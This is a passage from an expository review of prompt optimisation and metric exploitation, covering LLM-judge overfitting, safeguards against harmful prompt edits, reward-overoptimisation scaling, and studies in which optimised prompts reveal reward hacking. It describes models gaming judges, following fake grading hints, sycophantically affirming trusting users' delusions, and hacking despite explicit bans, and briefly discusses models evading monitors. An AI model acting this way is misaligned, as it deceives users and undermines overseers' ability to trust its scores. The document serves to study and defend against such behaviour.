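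Optimising a judge's prompt brings back the problem of lucky selection. Wahi reports 80 per cent exact agreement on a subset of 15 projects used for tuning, and 51.9 per cent on all 54 with the same prompt. If the 15 are among the 54, these figures imply 12 matches in the subset and 16 among the other 39, or 41 per cent. (In another passage, Wahi gives the size of the subset as ten.)

Overfitting may not account for the whole drop, because the labels also changed. Senior engineers rated 15 of the 54 projects. For the rest, Wahi used ratings from a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. Agreement on those 39 projects is therefore agreement with another model, and some mismatches could be that model's mistakes. The same applies to the six rounds of calibration. Wahi acknowledges that this gives a language model the kind of authority the report argues against, but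 says no other benchmark was affordable.

These weaknesses matter more as developers use optimised rubrics to score other searches, which *SPLICE* describes as increasingly common. Any error left in a rubric after the first search becomes part of what the second search optimises for.

A developer can also regrade the winning outputs with a different judge. Wu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 both to guide their Prompt Duel Optimizer and to score its final prompts on one dataset. They then had judges from other model families grade the saved outputs of ten prompts from their method and ten from a rival method, SPO. Their method led by 4.68 to 4.50 under the original judge and stayed ahead under every other judge. The lead therefore probably didn't depend on a peculiarity of Llama, though all the judges could share a fault.

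Another option is to require the judge to quote evidence. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of weight training, found that answers increasingly contained claims to satisfy the rubric but left out the required content. To correct this, it regraded the answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each point, and removed the credit if the quotation was missing or only a heading.

### Checks that outrank the judge

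Wahi keeps LLM judges but does not let them make the final decision. One model diagnoses failures, another writes a small edit to the prompt, and a third reviews the edit. None of them can open files or apply a change. An ordinary program runs the tests and applies the edit.

Before the reviewing model sees an edit, the program checks it mechanically and rejects it if it adds more than one example, makes too many changes, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. The reviewing model cannot overrule a rejection. The format check should catch a gutted rubric like the one in the prototype. These checks also use very little compute. In one run on 100 cases, the models used about 15,000 tokens to write and review an edit, while testing used about 45 million.

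If an edit passes, the program tests the new prompt on the training cases and reverses the edit if the pass rate falls. It also keeps a fixed held-out set of cases that the models never see, and reads only the overall pass rate on them. In the 100-case run, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi presents this as the one result that supports a claim of generalisation, but 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set.

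The most unusual safeguard came from a mistake in a contract case, whose reference answer treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation. No competent reader would give that answer, so an agent that passed the case must have obtained it some other way. Wahi now plants such "canary" cases deliberately and treats a perfect score as a warning. The method can reveal an unforeseen leak, but it would miss an agent that used stored answers only for some cases. The canary presumably must also stay hidden from the optimiser model, which might otherwise try to "fix" the failure, as it did with the mislabelled agreement.

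Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, Wahi logged 13 interventions.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed the impossible case | 1 |

The most harmful edit lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent before the program reversed it. The reviewing model had approved this edit and the other five that lowered the pass rate. It could judge whether an edit was sensibly written, but could not predict how the agent would behave with it.

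Wahi overstates the record by describing all 13 as harmful promotions that did not happen. The placeholder entry refers to the gutted rubric, and the search did promote that prompt until a person intervened. Two edits had too many examples because the optimiser model's instructions allowed three per round, while the program allowed one. The log also has no comparison with a system that lacked the safeguards, so we cannot tell from it how much they improved the final prompts.

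### What remained unsolved

The vocabulary preamble would get past most of these safeguards. It needs no extra examples, doesn't tell the agent to do anything forbidden and keeps the output format intact. It would raise the pass rate on the training cases, while the impossible case would still fail, as it should. Wahi suggests that the frozen held-out cases would reveal the worst such drift, but if the same judge grades those cases, their pass rate would rise too. Only the reviewing model or a person might object to the preamble.

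That model is itself an LLM judge, and the optimiser model writes edits to pass its review. If the judge rejects an edit, the optimiser can try up to three times and can use the earlier objections. An edit that passes on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better suited to the judge. Wahi limits the number of attempts for this reason, but does not claim that the limit solves the problem.

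Three of the eleven kinds of failure in the report have no mechanical safeguard. In one, the judge ranks a trivial fault above a serious one. For example, the judge failed an agent that had flagged an illegal 36-month contract term but not a stray semicolon in the same clause. In another, the judge rejects a sound explanation because its wording differs from the reference. Deciding which fault matters more, or whether two explanations agree, requires understanding the text, which is why the developer used a language model as the judge.

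The mechanical checks also cannot distinguish a legitimate rule from one fitted to the test cases. A limit on contract length might come from a published standard, or the optimiser model might have added it because three failing contracts happened to exceed it. The wording could be identical in both cases, but only the published standard gives a reason to expect the limit to hold for the next contract.

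## Is prompt search more prone to exploiting a metric than weight training or best-of-n selection?

A judge that overrates formal apologies can also skew weight training and best-of-n selection. If the shop trains its model's weights on the judge's scores, the model will gradually apologise more. In best-of-n selection, the shop leaves the weights and the prompt alone, draws n replies to each email and sends the one with the highest score. This would favour replies that happened to contain an apology.

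The evidence does not support a general ranking of the three methods. Which one does the most damage depends on where the metric's errors lie and how strongly each method optimises the metric.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which three OpenAI researchers compared weight training with best-of-n. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model (a language model that scores answers) in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then used reinforcement learning or best-of-n to find answers that the smaller models scored highly. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the "gold" score from the large model rose and then fell.

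They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had moved the model from its original behaviour. The divergence is the average, over the changed system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. An unchanged system has a divergence of 0. If a system always gives the same answer, its divergence is about 0.7 if the original gave that answer half the time, and 5.3 if the original gave it one time in 200.

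With $d$ for the KL divergence, the gold score's improvement under best-of-n followed

$$\alpha\sqrt{d} - \beta d,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. The first term dominates early on and the second later, so the gold score peaks when $\sqrt{d} = \alpha/2\beta$. The researchers chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 draws, and it also fitted a later test with up to 60,000.

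Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to damage them, so it looks slower to exploit the metric when judged by divergence. But when the researchers compared the methods at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the two looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare different methods.

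A better metric helps both methods. Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score that each could reach. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the peak under best-of-n grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, so each further gain takes many times more data. The OpenAI experiments did not include prompt search, and their gold standard was also a model.

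### When selection starts to do harm

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways true quality can change as n increases: it can improve throughout, improve and then fall, fall and then improve, or fall from the start. They call the point at which an improvement turns into a decline the "hacking threshold".

They also present a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point, but it seems to need a further condition. Suppose a model has five possible outputs. In order of increasing score, their probabilities are 0.9, 0.09, 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and their true qualities are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Average quality under best-of-n is then 0.72 with 30 draws, 0.28 with 300, 0.69 with 3,000 and 0.05 with 30,000. The theorem holds if true quality rises and falls at most once as the score increases. A metric with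 two faults can break that condition, so the first decline does not always mark the best stopping point.

Khalaf and colleagues' remedy is soft best-of-n, which relies less on the top score. It picks output $i$, with score $r_i$, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$. The choice is random when $\lambda$ is zero and approaches ordinary best-of-n as $\lambda$ grows. They tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a score that was accurate except among the top 5 per cent of answers, where higher scores meant worse answers. From about 50 draws, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

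Choosing $\lambda$ this way requires a sample of outputs with both true scores and metric scores. The benefit of soft selection also varies. It was modest in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that choose physical actions, and no single setting was best on both measures for every type of error.

### Adding prompts to the comparison

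In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi puts all three methods into one framework. The paper contains definitions, short proofs and a numerical example, but no new experiments with language models. It describes each method by the set of behaviours it can reach within a budget. Best-of-n can return only replies sampled from the model. Prompt search can reach only behaviours that some prompt of the permitted length can produce. Weight training can shift probabilities more freely, but may need a lot of feedback to find a particular change.

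One result limits how much the proxy gap can grow. Let $M$ be the width of the range that the metric's errors cover, from its largest underestimate to its largest overestimate. If a method moves the system by a KL divergence of $d$, averaged over inputs, the proxy gap changes by at most

$$M\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}}.$$

The average error can change only as much as probability moves between outputs, and Pinsker's inequality limits that movement to $\sqrt{d/2}$. The bound applies to all three methods, provided that someone controls $d$. It does not show whether performance on the task improves.

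A second result does rank two methods when one can reach every behaviour that the other can. That method's worst possible proxy gap is at least as large as the other's. This would apply to weight training and prompt search if training could reproduce the effect of every permitted prompt. Wahi points out that this condition has to be shown for the particular model and training method. Even then, the result compares only the worst behaviour each method can reach, and a prompt search might find a bad behaviour sooner.

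A small change in the output distribution can exploit a metric more than a large one. Wahi's counterexample has three outputs, each with a probability of one third and a true quality of 0. The metric wrongly gives the second output a score of 1, so the proxy gap starts at 0.33. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 gives a KL divergence of 0.28 and reduces the gap to 0.15. Changing them instead to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 gives a divergence of only 0.013 but increases the gap to 0.40, because the wrongly scored output becomes more likely.

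### Five replies and two faulty metrics

Wahi's main example has five possible outputs, which could be five replies to one of the shop's emails. Two metrics, proxy A and proxy B, score them with different errors.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under the original model | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| True quality | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
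| Score under proxy A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Score under proxy B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Proxy A ranks the first three replies correctly but overrates the two rarest, replies 4 and 5. As n grows, best-of-n helps at first because it finds reply 3 more often, then does harm as replies 4 and 5 start to appear in the samples.

Take eight draws. Best-of-8 returns reply 3 if all eight draws are reply 3 or lower but not all are reply 2 or lower. The chance is

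$$0.96^8 - 0.80^8 = 0.721 - 0.168 = 0.554.$$

The same method gives chances of 0.004, 0.164, 0.239 and 0.039 for replies 1, 2, 4 and 5. True quality is therefore

$$0.164 \times 0.50 + 0.554 \times 0.90 + 0.239 \times 0.40 + 0.039 \times 0.10 = 0.68.$$

| Draws | Score under proxy A | True quality | Chance of returning reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 2.0% |
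| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 7.7% |
| 1,024 | above 0.99 | 0.10 | 99.4% |

Wang and colleagues call this effect amplification. An error that hardly mattered in the original model's outputs comes to dominate them.

Wahi models weight training and prompt search with simple formulas. For weight training, the formula multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$ and rescales the results. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 20, true quality peaks at 0.67, then falls to 0.40. A prompt can shift the probabilities only along one fixed direction, towards replies 3 to 5 or back towards reply 1, and only up to a limit. Under proxy A, the prompt with the highest score has a true quality of 0.60.

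At a score of 0.79, the prompt has the lowest true quality of the three methods, because its fixed direction makes it add replies 4 and 5 along with reply 3. At the same score, best-of-9 has a true quality of 0.68 and the stand-in for weight training has 0.67. The prompt looks safest at the end of the search mainly because its score cannot rise above 0.79.

Proxy B overrates reply 1, which the original model already gives half the time. With this proxy, the permitted prompt change raises the proxy score from 0.75 to 0.87 but lowers true quality from 0.31 to 0.04. Best-of-n lowers true quality almost as far, to 0.05, after only four draws.

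The prompt's KL divergence is only 0.44 in this case, compared with 1.11 for best-of-8 under proxy A, which more than doubled true quality. The errors in proxy B span a range of 0.95, so the bound limits the growth of the proxy gap to 0.44. The gap grows by 0.39, close to that limit, so a small divergence was enough for substantial harm. For best-of-8 under proxy A, the limit is 0.75 and the gap grows by only 0.10.

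These formulas prove that the methods' ranking can change when only the metric changes. They do not show how real prompts or training behave. Wahi chose the prompt's direction and limit for illustration, and different choices could change which method comes out worst.

### A cap on edits is not a cap on behaviour

Best-of-n selection can move a system only so far, because its KL divergence from the original is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 draws and only about 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning often penalises divergence. Prompt searches more often cap the number of edits, examples or tokens, which puts no comparable limit on how much behaviour can change.

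Suppose the shop's model opens 2 per cent of its replies with a formal apology. Somebody adds "Begin with a formal apology" to the prompt, and the share rises to 90 per cent. Even if nothing else changes, the KL divergence is 3.2, about as much as best-of-n can produce with 65 draws. A page of advice that the model already follows might produce almost no divergence. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews studies in which formatting changes alone made large differences to performance on the same task.

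Wahi also notes that a single edit can get around a cap by replacing a large block of text, and that a limit on each round does not stop small edits from accumulating over many rounds. Edit caps are still useful because they restrict how much test material a rewrite can copy at once and make each change easier to review, but only a measurement of behaviour can justify using the bound.

A developer who can see the model's probabilities can make that measurement by sampling replies under the new prompt, computing each reply's log-probability under the new and old prompts, and averaging the difference. Companies that offer models online may not provide these probabilities, and estimates for long replies can be noisy. Where the measurement is impractical, Wahi suggests checking for changes in behaviour on a separate set of inputs.

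Limits on separate methods also do not add up when a developer combines the methods. In the five-reply example, best-of-8 with the original prompt returns reply 5 about 4 per cent of the time under proxy A. The strongest permitted prompt raises the chance of drawing reply 5 from 0.5 to 10.8 per cent, and best-of-8 with that prompt returns it 60 per cent of the time. The best-of-n limit still holds, but only relative to the new prompt.

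### Which method finds more loopholes?

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with three methods that don't change the model's weights. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, on subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents. The task model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans to score well. It was not told to look for loopholes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash simulated the results. After each round, the program added a rule against every loophole the model had successfully used.

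Of the 72 sets, 32 came from real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. Liu and colleagues removed the fixes and counted how many of the old loopholes each method rediscovered. Another 20 sets contained loopholes planted for the experiment, and the last 20 moved these to fictional worlds.

All four methods had the same number of rollouts. Best-of-n used them in a single round, without access to the new rules. Repeated prompting and reinforcement learning both had access to the growing list of rules. The fourth method was an evolutionary search adapted from EvoPrompt. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes each method found, and its final column averages over all 72 sets.

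| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 46.1 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 56.1 |

Reinforcement learning had a clear lead on the real rules, where 91 per cent of its strategies matched a known loophole, compared with 79 per cent for EvoPrompt, and an LLM judge rated its plans as more feasible. But it was slightly behind EvoPrompt on the planted loopholes and well behind both EvoPrompt and best-of-n in the fictional worlds. Over all 72 sets, it led EvoPrompt by only 1.3 points.

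Liu and colleagues suggest that real rules favour reinforcement learning because they contain several interacting loopholes, so it helps to keep adapting after the first one closes. Training can also carry over between tasks: a model trained only on the real rules scored more than 15 points higher on both of the other sets than a model trained directly on them, which would put it ahead of every method in the table. That figure comes from the best of several saved versions, so luck may have inflated it, and the other methods did not get the extra practice.

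In the paper, reinforcement learning found 1.4 times as many known loopholes as repeated prompting across the real rules. The paper also reports a 25-fold advantage for reinforcement learning, but this compares points scored in a single simulation about social-media engagement, not numbers of loopholes. Repeated prompting scored at most 720 points there, and reinforcement learning scored about 25 times as many.

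A KL penalty did little to stop the exploitation. On three sets of real rules, reinforcement learning found 70 per cent of the loopholes without a penalty and between 67 and 73 per cent with penalties of various strengths. The penalty discourages large changes in behaviour, but it only slightly penalises an exploit close to the original behaviour.

The experiment is good evidence that updating the weights can uncover loopholes that the other methods miss. It is weaker evidence about prompt search in general, because it did not include GEPA or any other method that reads detailed feedback, and it counted distinct loopholes instead of measuring how far true quality fell. The choice of model also seems to matter as much as the method. When Liu and colleagues trained four other models the same way, those models found 46 to 52 per cent of the real loopholes, fewer than Qwen3-30B-A3B found with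 best-of-n alone.

### What would justify a ranking?

Ranking the methods mathematically would require proof that one can produce every behaviour another can, for the model and budgets in question, and the ranking would cover only the worst possible behaviour. To find out which exploits a metric more in practice, researchers would have to run all three on the same task model, with the same starting prompt, metric and budget, and measure true quality separately. The searches would also need the same information, since an optimiser model that receives written feedback may find both good rules and exploits faster than one that receives only a score.

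Such a study should compare true quality at equal metric scores as well as at the end of each search. In the five-reply example under proxy A, the prompt has the highest true quality of the three at the end, but the lowest at a score of 0.79. The study should also include both metrics that overrate rare outputs and metrics that overrate common ones, because the damage took many draws under proxy A but very few under proxy B. Experiments that compare GEPA with reinforcement learning on deliberately exploitable rewards come closer to this design, but a ranking from one set of metrics might not hold for a metric with different faults.

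## Can reading an optimised prompt show that it exploits the metric?

A prompt search produces text that anyone can read. Suppose the judge scoring a shop's replies to customers overrates formal apologies. Training the model's weights would spread the habit across millions of numbers, but a prompt search is likely to produce a line such as "Begin with a formal apology". A reader can ask whether customers want that, and delete the line if they don't.

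Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested how far this advantage goes. They described the study in a February post, *Paper: Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, and updated the paper in June. They optimised prompts for tasks whose rewards they had deliberately made exploitable, using GEPA, Agrawal and colleagues' search method in which the optimiser model reads feedback on failures. They then checked whether the winning prompts described the exploits, and whether deleting those descriptions stopped the exploits.

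### Why a prompt might reveal more than written reasoning

A popular way to catch reward hacking in a trained model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Biddulph and Carroll list several weaknesses of this method. Some models answer without any written reasoning, and the reasoning of others could become unreadable. A model also need not write down a decision that it can make in a single pass through its network, so a decision to flatter a user may not show up, while exploits in coding tasks tend to because they usually take planning. Each chain of thought covers only one case, so a strange behaviour on rare inputs stays hidden until the model receives such an input. Finding an exploit in the reasoning also provides no direct way to remove it from the weights.

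Prompt search keeps the model's weights fixed, so any change in behaviour must come from the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll expect that when an exploit earns reward, the optimiser model will write instructions for it in plain English. They call methods that store what they learn in readable form "legible learning".

The first step of this argument is true by construction, but the second needs evidence, because a prompt can cause a behaviour without describing it. For example, GrIPS raised accuracy with some edited instructions that no longer made sense to people. EvoPrompt's best prompt for classifying questions included an instruction to answer them.

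A comment on the post likens the idea to imitative generalisation, an earlier proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes the aim as getting the answers a person would give after learning from all the data the model has learned from, with people supervising how that learning carries over to new cases. It also describes the proposal as too unfinished to count as an algorithm, and the commenter knew of no experiments on it. GEPA is a much simpler procedure. People can read what it has learned, but it selects prompts only by their scores.

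### Three rewards with known faults

The first setting, Hinted MMLU, uses multiple-choice questions from a widely used test of academic knowledge. Half of the questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint when there is one and answering correctly otherwise. Some hints are fake computer scripts that appear to grade the response against a particular answer.

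In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas, such as whether their tiles are tracking them. The task model also sees "memories" of past conversations, which show that some users follow AI advice uncritically while others check it. The reward favours agreeing only with the trusting users. Biddulph and Carroll designed this setting to capture how training on users' feedback might teach a model to flatter people.

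In Word Chain, the task model builds a chain in which each pair of neighbouring words belongs to a familiar phrase. For example, ROCK, ROLL, DICE works because of "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". The model must then criticise its own chain, and an LLM judge reads both. Admitting that a link is weak can lead the judge to reject the link, so insisting that every link is sound earns more reward. This fault resembles the one in Wahi's compliance suites, where a preamble full of approved vocabulary raised the judge's scores.

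### What the prompts and the reasoning stated

A model that seldom uses an exploit has few occasions to mention it, so Biddulph and Carroll compared prompted and trained models across a range of hacking rates (the share of responses that use the exploit). They checked whether GEPA's prompts described the exploit and whether models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in their chain of thought. In all three settings, a large majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit, while models that hacked at similar rates after reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently.

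One sycophancy prompt gives the task model a complete procedure, starting with an instruction to "Determine the Reality" from the user's memories. Users who consult professionals or cross-check facts count as sceptics, and the model should tell them that their suspicion is a delusion, a stress reaction or a mistake. Users who act on advice "without review" count as believers, and the model should treat their suspicion as "objectively true". Much of the rest concerns style, including heavy use of bold type. Biddulph and Carroll also developed a way to delete instructions that do not contribute to the reward. This left the rule for sorting users and brief guidelines for answering each group.

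The models trained with reinforcement learning disclosed less in their reasoning. They only sometimes wrote that they did not believe the user's claims, and very rarely mentioned the user's trust in AI as a reason for agreeing.

The prompt never uses words like "flattery" or "deception", so a program searching for them would find nothing. A person would notice the problem at once, because the facts change with the user. Other exploits are harder to recognise. Wahi's preamble, for example, could pass for a house style, and a reader would need to know what the judge rewards to see anything wrong with it.

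The comparison also favours prompts because Biddulph and Carroll chose settings in which a model can hack without reasoning about it. The results don't show that prompts reveal more than a chain of thought does when an exploit takes planning. Prompts do make it easier for a developer to look for exploits, because a policy has to appear only once in a prompt but again in the chain of thought for each response. The developer can therefore read one text instead of thousands.

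A language model can do some of the reading. *PREFPO*, which introduces a prompt optimiser of the same name, calls it "prompt hacking" when a prompt games the evaluation criteria instead of satisfying them. In tests by PrefPO's developers, an LLM judge flagged 37.2 per cent of PrefPO's prompts for this, and 85.8 per cent of those from TextGrad, an earlier optimiser that revises prompts using a model's written criticism. A flag doesn't show that the suspicious text raised the score. The answer key in Lumer and colleagues' winning prompt looked like cheating, but they found no sign that it earned any reward.

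Optimisation can make prompts long and repetitive, which makes a single harmful line easier to miss. TextGrad's prompts grew to as much as 14.7 times their starting length, compared with 4.7 times for PrefPO, and 34 per cent of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive.

### Deleting the exploit

In the next step, which Biddulph and Carroll call sanitisation, a language model deletes the instructions that describe the exploit and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. This generally lowered the proxy reward and the hacking rate, and raised the true reward.

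They illustrate this with the shortened sycophancy prompt. After sanitisation, it tells the model to point out when there is no scientific evidence, cite psychology and stress, and recommend professional help. The rule for sorting users is gone, along with the instructions for agreeing with believers. (In the experiments themselves, they did not combine shortening with sanitisation.)

Suppose a judge scores apologetic replies 5 points too high. Adding an apology that makes the replies 2 points worse would then raise their score by 3 points, so the proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls. If the search also added an instruction to look up the order first, which makes the replies 4 points better, the replies would improve by 2 points overall and their score would rise by 7.

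| Prompt | Judge's score | True quality | Replies with an unneeded apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 70 | 66 | 0% |
| Winning prompt | 77 | 68 | 100% |
| Sanitised prompt | 74 | 70 | 0% |

Deleting the apology lowers the judge's score by 3 points and raises true quality by 2. A developer who saw only the judge's score would think the deletion had made the prompt worse. Wahi's safeguards, which reverse any edit that lowers the pass rate, would restore the apology. The search might also restore it if the developer continued searching from the sanitised prompt with the same judge.

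Biddulph and Carroll could tell that sanitisation had helped because they had built the settings and could measure the true reward. Other developers need a separate measure of quality, because the metric falls whether sanitisation deletes an exploit or a useful rule.

Sanitisation sometimes made hacking less frequent than with the original prompt but did not eliminate it. In a few cases, the language model deleted the main description of an exploit but left phrases that still encouraged it. One sycophancy prompt told the task model to use jargon like "Neurological", "Quantum", "Surveillance" and "RFID", which tended to make it support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. In Hinted MMLU, a line describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the answer from the fake script more often. Examples of the exploit can also encourage it, even without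 an instruction to imitate them.

Biddulph and Carroll think that a person could probably spot such passages, since each search returns only one prompt. That is plausible for the jargon, because "Quantum" is out of place in a reply about bathroom tiles. The line about the grading script is harder to spot because it reads like ordinary background, and its effect depends on hints in the questions, which someone reading only the prompt would not see. A developer would have to run the sanitised prompt and measure the hacking rate again to know whether the deletion had worked.

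Banning hacking in the prompt does not reliably prevent it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle and two other puzzles, each with a hidden solution and a logical bug to exploit. The prompts ranged from the bare rules to an explicit ban on hacking. Models still sometimes hacked under the ban. Each combination of model, puzzle and prompt type had only ten games, too few to measure precisely how much the ban helped.

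Another comment on the post suggests training a sanitised prompt into the model's weights to avoid paying for a long prompt on every request. This would also train in the effects of any leftover phrases, which the developer could no longer remove by editing the prompt.

### Learning from a trained teacher

In two of the three settings, no GEPA prompt matched reinforcement learning's reward. Biddulph and Carroll point out that GEPA makes a few large changes while reinforcement learning makes many small ones, and that some strategies may be hard to put into words.

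Showing GEPA example responses from a "teacher", a model already trained on the same task with reinforcement learning, narrowed the gap. The examples helped even without the teacher's chain of thought, so the method might also work with teachers whose reasoning is missing or unintelligible. A prompt optimised this way also describes, at least in part, what the teacher learned in training.

The part of the trained model's behaviour that the prompt fails to reproduce is worrying because it could include an exploit that is hard to describe. One commenter proposed running the trained model and the prompted model on the same inputs and averaging the difference between their internal activations. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, might then indicate what was missing. Researchers could add the finding to the prompt and run GEPA again.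 So far this is only a suggestion.

The same commenter argued that the method avoids a known danger in interpretability research, which is that a model trained to look harmless to a monitoring tool may learn to evade the tool. GEPA's score does not depend on whether a prompt looks harmless, so the argument seems right for the procedure Biddulph and Carroll used. It would fail if a developer rejected suspicious prompts during the search and let the search continue, because the surviving exploits would be those the developer could not recognise. Sanitising the prompt once, after the search has finished, does not select for hidden exploits in this way.

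Prompts can also be unreadable. Methods that use a model's gradients can find random-looking strings that steer its behaviour. Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce a prompt like that, and they do not expect it to unless somebody trains the optimiser model to write unreadable prompts. Training an optimiser model only on the scores of its prompts might carry a milder version of this risk, since that training would not reward clear writing.

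### Testing a reward before training on it

Biddulph and Carroll suggest using prompt search to test a reinforcement learning environment (its tasks, tools and scoring program) before training a model's weights in it. A developer would read the winning prompt and fix any exploits it described. In Hinted MMLU, the prompt could reveal that the questions contain accidental hints. In Word Chain, it could show that the judge should not see the model's comments on its own work.

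A prompt can also show what effect an intended part of the reward has. The sycophancy prompts often told the task model to send sceptical users to mental health professionals, because one criterion was that replies to those users should suggest talking to a human.

Faults are worth finding early because training can spread their effects. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training organisations of AI agents, cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit coding environments also became more likely to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. But some faults may do little harm. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a pre-registered experiment on leaky tests for short programming problems, which found a difference of only 0.20 points in held-out results.

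Real environments have many faults. Avalon-M1's developers audited their environments before training but still made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. Among public environments, SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and SWE-Gym left the correct repair in the project's version history. Other environments were broken in ways that no prompt could have exploited for a higher score. TMax-15K, for example, lacked programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

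A prompt search could plausibly have found the version-history leak, because the rule "Look for the repair in the version history" would help on many tasks. Such a search is less suited to finding a fault that affects only one task, since mentioning that fault in a shared prompt would add little to the overall score.

Developers can also set agents to look for exploits. *Auditing Reward Hackability* describes "Hacker-Fixer loops", in which agents acting as hacker, fixer and solver examined 1,968 command-line tasks and found 323 that could be hacked, about one in six. GEPA is not instructed to look for faults, so any exploit in its prompt is one that the optimiser model arrived at while trying to raise the reward.

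A suspected exploit has to be confirmed, whichever method finds it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* does this by running the exploit, and notes that an LLM judge in another study identified malicious code repairs with only 55.4 per cent accuracy. The equivalent test for a prompt is to delete the suspicious line and score the prompt again on held-out examples.

A prompt that mentions no exploit is much weaker evidence that an environment is sound, because the search may have missed an exploit. In Liu and colleagues' loophole experiments, an evolutionary search simpler than GEPA missed nearly half of the known loopholes in real regulations.

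The search can also miss an exploit that the task model already uses. This happened in an early version of Word Chain, which asked the model to assess its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye". The model often wrote no criticism even before optimisation, so it didn't need a prompt telling it to leave the criticism out. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. They warn that testing a real environment may require a model that does not already hack. Such a model may be hard to find, because models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* hacked even when the prompt forbade it.

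One commenter recommended running the search several times with different random seeds and comparing the prompts. This makes sense because GEPA can produce very different prompts in different runs. If each run's prompt had a 40 per cent chance of describing a particular exploit, the chance that no prompt described it would fall from 60 per cent with one run to about 8 per cent with five independent runs.

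Repetition does not help with exploits that the task model cannot yet carry out when the search takes place. Weight training can make the model more capable, which is why Avalon-M1's developers write that "the real test came during training". Xiaomi's developers had the same concern about *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). They used hacking agents to screen their environments over several rounds, then checked the model's work throughout training for shortcuts the agents had missed. Their grading system gave no reward for confirmed hacks, which stayed below 2 per cent of all attempts, not counting any hacks the checks missed.

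## What does prompt optimisation do to benchmark scores and comparisons between models?

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method, and usually give every model the same prompt. Prompt optimisation complicates these comparisons, because a better prompt can raise a model's score without any change to the model.

An evaluation is valid if its score supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the score does not. A GSM8K maths question asked how many trees a man has left after a decade of planting and felling. The model correctly calculated 91 but ended its response with "after 10 years". The scoring program took the last number, 10, as the answer and marked it wrong. That mark is accurate for this combination of model, prompt and scoring program,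 but it is not evidence that the model is bad at arithmetic.

A benchmark score measures a model together with its prompt and the software around it. A single fixed prompt may understate what the model can do, while a prompt tuned on the benchmark may overstate it, because the search may have found a prompt that scored well by chance or that exploits quirks of the benchmark that real tasks do not share. The *DSPy* paper (2023) proposed replacing the question of how models compare on GSM8K with "how they compare on GSM8K with program P when compiled with strategy S". P is the program that calls the model, and S is the method that produces its prompts.

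### Optimising the prompt for every model

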